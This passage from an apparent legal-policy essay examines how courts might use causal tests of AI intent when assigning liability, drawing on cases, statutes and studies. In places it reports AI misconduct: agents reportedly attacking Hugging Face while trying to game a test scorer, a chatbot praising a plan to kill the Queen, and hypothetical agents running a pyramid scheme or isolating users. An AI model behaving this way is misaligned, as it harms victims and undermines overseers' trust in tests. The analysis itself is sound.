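American cases suggest how courts might use such evidence. An article in Just Security concludes that a manufacturer's criminal liability may depend on how predictable the harm was and how the manufacturer responded to warnings. Indiana prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous but ignored the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in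 which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A positive result on a causal test would also be a warning, and it could be more informative than a list of accidents because it would show that the system is likely to cause the harm again whenever doing so is useful.

The same evidence would do less to show that a developer helped a user commit a crime, because American prosecutors generally have to prove that the developer meant to help. Staff at the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them, and a jury convicted three of its executives. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. By analogy, proof that a model intended to help a fraudster wouldn't show that its developer intended to, unless the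 developer had shaped the model for that purpose.

California's suit against OpenAI also relies on foreseeability. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On that theory, California doesn't have to prove what the agents were after, but their aims could still affect what OpenAI should have foreseen. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked. If OpenAI had seen earlier models try to trick scorers, the attack would be harder to call a surprise.

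Developers may stop running tests if the results can be used against them. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only people who already suspect something, so legislators might have to require testing.

### When nobody chose the rule

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, and its software made two customers buy ether from B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program offered this price because its programmer had set it as a fallback for when market data was too scarce. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

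Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake about the price. This defence required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. The trial judge looked to the programmer's state of mind because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had made it do. The majority on appeal took the same approach and found that the programmer hadn't set the price in order to exploit such a mistake. Lord Mance dissented and would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Ashton quotes his view that the law must adapt to algorithms and AI to give the results "that reason and justice would lead one to expect".

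The majority's reasoning works because a person chose the fallback price for a reason, more than because the program was deterministic. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, if developers freeze its weights and remove the randomness from its output, but nobody chose the rule it follows. If a recommender learned to polarise users for clicks without its engineers ever considering this, what they knew when they wrote the code would not explain why the system does it.

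A causal test can supply the missing fact about the system, but a court would still need a rule that connects this fact to a person. The court could hold the company responsible for whatever its system intended, as with an employee, or only for intentions the company should have discovered by testing. *Quoine* doesn't settle which rule applies, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for systems that could be said to have minds of their own.

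### A program that sets rents

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine three features of an AI system: its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. They then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows for how each influenced the others. Each arrow gets a light, moderate or heavy weight depending on the three features. An AI system is never liable in this graph, but its features help show how much responsibility belongs to the people behind it.

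One case study is RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases and occupancy and adopted recommended rents above the competitive level. The law against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, which is hard to find if the landlords only dealt with the software.

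Mukherjee and Chang give a heavy weight to the arrow from RealPage to its software. On goals, the government's complaint alleges that the software replaces competition with coordination. On prediction, the software relied on data that competitors couldn't legally have shared with one another directly. On safety design, landlords allegedly had to justify departing from a recommendation, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" handled disagreements. Mukherjee and Chang treat the landlords' decision to hand over pricing to a common program as the agreement. A federal court found a similar theory plausible when it let a private class action proceed. In November 2025, a court gave preliminary approval to settlements in which 27 landlords would pay a total of $141.8 million, though a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

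This graph has no functions or probabilities, so unlike a causal influence model, it doesn't let courts calculate what the software would have done in a different situation. Mukherjee and Chang expect courts to judge the weights with the help of experts. They also look for a system's goal in documents such as its reward function. These documents are good evidence of what the developers wanted, but training can produce a different goal, as it did in the agent that ran past the coin.

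A causal test could show what the software was optimising. Suppose, for illustration, that two landlords can each charge a high or a low rent. Each earns 10 if both charge the high rent and 6 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low rent, that landlord attracts more tenants and earns 12, while the other earns 3. An experimenter tells the program that the rival will charge the high rent whatever happens:

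| What the program maximises | Usual rent | Rent if the rival is certain to stay high |
|---|---|---|
| Its client's profit, with no thought of retaliation | low | low |
| Its client's profit, expecting the rival to retaliate against a low rent | high | low |
| The two landlords' joint profit | high | high |

The last two programs charge the same rent in normal use, but only the last one is built to coordinate. This distinction could matter in court because pricing algorithms have learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, in experiments cited by Mukherjee and Chang. Even so, showing that the program maximises joint profit wouldn't prove that the landlords agreed to this. The court would need evidence of what they understood when they signed up.

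### Agents that direct people

The people around an AI system may be working for it. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One listing was for someone to bring an agent's user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook also imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and organise meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and each worker may know too little about the scheme to be guilty.

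Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five such scenarios: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers. Of the 20 outcomes, one is clear liability, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no liability. Five of those nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, so the count overstates the gap in liability. It is more worrying that every human involved could escape liability in four of the five scenarios.

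A causal test can't make any of these people guilty, but it could support a worker's claim of innocence. Suppose the agent divided the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. Investigators could rerun the agent with workers who already know the whole plan and have agreed to it. If the agent no longer divides the job, it probably did so originally to keep the workers ignorant.

The test could also help when a system encourages a crime. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika chatbot he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because in English law even slight encouragement can be enough. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot that praises every plan may have no such aim. One could check how it responds when the user says he will go ahead whatever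 it replies. If it still approves, it probably wasn't approving in order to encourage him.

Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Users and workers would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers for public harms and systemic risks. Strict liability seems harsh for workers, since the agent may have hidden the facts that would have warned them.

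### Statutes that mention crimes or objectives

Legislators can avoid deciding whether an AI system has a guilty mind by asking whether its conduct would be a crime if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act does this. As the law firm Wiley summarises it in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting with no human oversight if its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault or theft "if committed by a human". Wiley also reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), will take effect on January 1, 2027.

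The original version of New York's RAISE Act referred more explicitly to mental states, covering conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers replaced much of that text with language similar to California's. The California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and also refers to conduct that would be murder, assault or theft if a human had committed it. It covers only harms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

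Since murder and theft have mental elements, anyone applying these definitions has to decide what to assume about the hypothetical human. Imagine an agent that pays a bill with money from the wrong company's account. There are at least three ways to read the law:

- Only the outward conduct counts. Then nobody can tell whether this was theft or a mistake.
- The human has whatever mental state people usually have when they do such a thing. A court could then decide without examining the agent.
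- The human has the agent's own aims and beliefs. The payment is then theft only if the agent knew it had no right to the money.

A causal test would help only on the third reading, together with a test of what the agent believed. The definition for cyberattacks doesn't refer to a hypothetical human, so there is less need to establish intent.

Both laws impose duties such as transparency and reporting on developers, but neither makes them guilty of the murder or theft. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives New York's maximum civil penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A causal test might therefore be most useful before anything goes wrong. If it showed that a model takes other people's money whenever this helps with a task, the developer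 would have a risk to assess.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, deals more directly with what a system is trying to do. It prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because either is enough, a regulator who can measure the distortion doesn't need to prove that anyone or anything aimed at it.

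The test would be more useful when the effect is hard to measure. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about chatbots that gradually worsen someone's mental health through months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Suppose a chatbot discourages a lonely user from seeing friends. An experimenter could tell it that the user will chat just as much whether or not they see friends. If it stops discouraging the user, it had been isolating them to keep them chatting. A court would then have to decide whether "objective" includes a means to something else, as purpose does in criminal law, and whose purpose "purposefully" refers to. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, which leaves room for a test of the system.

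Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that regulators could use their intentionality score to decide how closely humans should supervise a system. They imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer and scores about 3 out of 4. At that level, the lawyer might have to approve important clauses, and developers might limit what the assistant remembers between drafts. The score could help set general safeguards, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the assistant had inserted a particular clause to cheat someone, because it measures how much a system behaves like something with intentions and doesn't identify what the system intends.

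### How people divide the blame

Jurors will have their own ideas about who caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States short stories in which a user talked to an AI system and the system hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the system from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

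| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the user much more for specifying the crime, which fits the causal definition of intention. In the first version, the user intends the hacking as a means to get money, and in the second the user intends only to get money. However, users whose AI came up with the whole plan got almost as much blame as those who had set it the goal of making money, so participants weren't judging by intention alone.

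When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. When the story also included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI.

Participants individually judged a fictional story with clear facts, whereas real jurors hear instructions and discuss the evidence. Still, the results suggest that jurors may assign much of the blame to an AI that isn't on trial. This could benefit human defendants, and evidence that the AI "intended" the harm might strengthen the effect. A judge who admits such evidence should probably explain that it doesn't by itself reduce anyone else's responsibility.

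### What a court would need before admitting a causal test

The trial judge in *Moloney* told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he had intended. Ashton points out that people can look inside an algorithm. Besides access to the code, a court would need a reliable method for inferring intent. Under the *Daubert* standard, which US federal courts apply to expert evidence, a judge can consider whether anyone has tested a method, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it. Causal tests of intention would currently do poorly on most of these criteria.

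Investigators would first need the exact version of the system, with its instructions, tools and records. METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to Krook, a case between *The New York Times* and Microsoft showed that a US court could order a company to preserve chat logs. Courts might need to order developers to preserve models too. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts appoint their own experts and use protective orders to keep trade secrets confidential.

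The experts would then need enough reruns. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 6 out of 10 reruns, but in only 2 out of 10 when it knows the outcome will happen anyway. If this knowledge made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If the counts were 60 and 20 out of 100, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Each rerun should also use a realistic simulation, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently.

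Both sides would also have to agree on the variables before seeing the results. If they can't, the expert could run the test with each side's diagram and tell the court whether the answer changes.

The test itself can mislead, for example if a sentence added to guarantee an outcome also changes what the model understands, and statistics from the reruns don't measure this risk. To estimate how often this happens, researchers could train systems with known aims and have examiners test them without knowing which is which. Suppose the test detected 90% of the recommenders that polarise users to get clicks, but also wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If one in ten recommenders on the market had this aim, out of 1,000 the test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45. A positive result would be right two times out of three. That might be enough in a civil case, where a claimant usually has to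 show only that something is more likely than not. A criminal court would need other evidence too, such as design documents or internal warnings.
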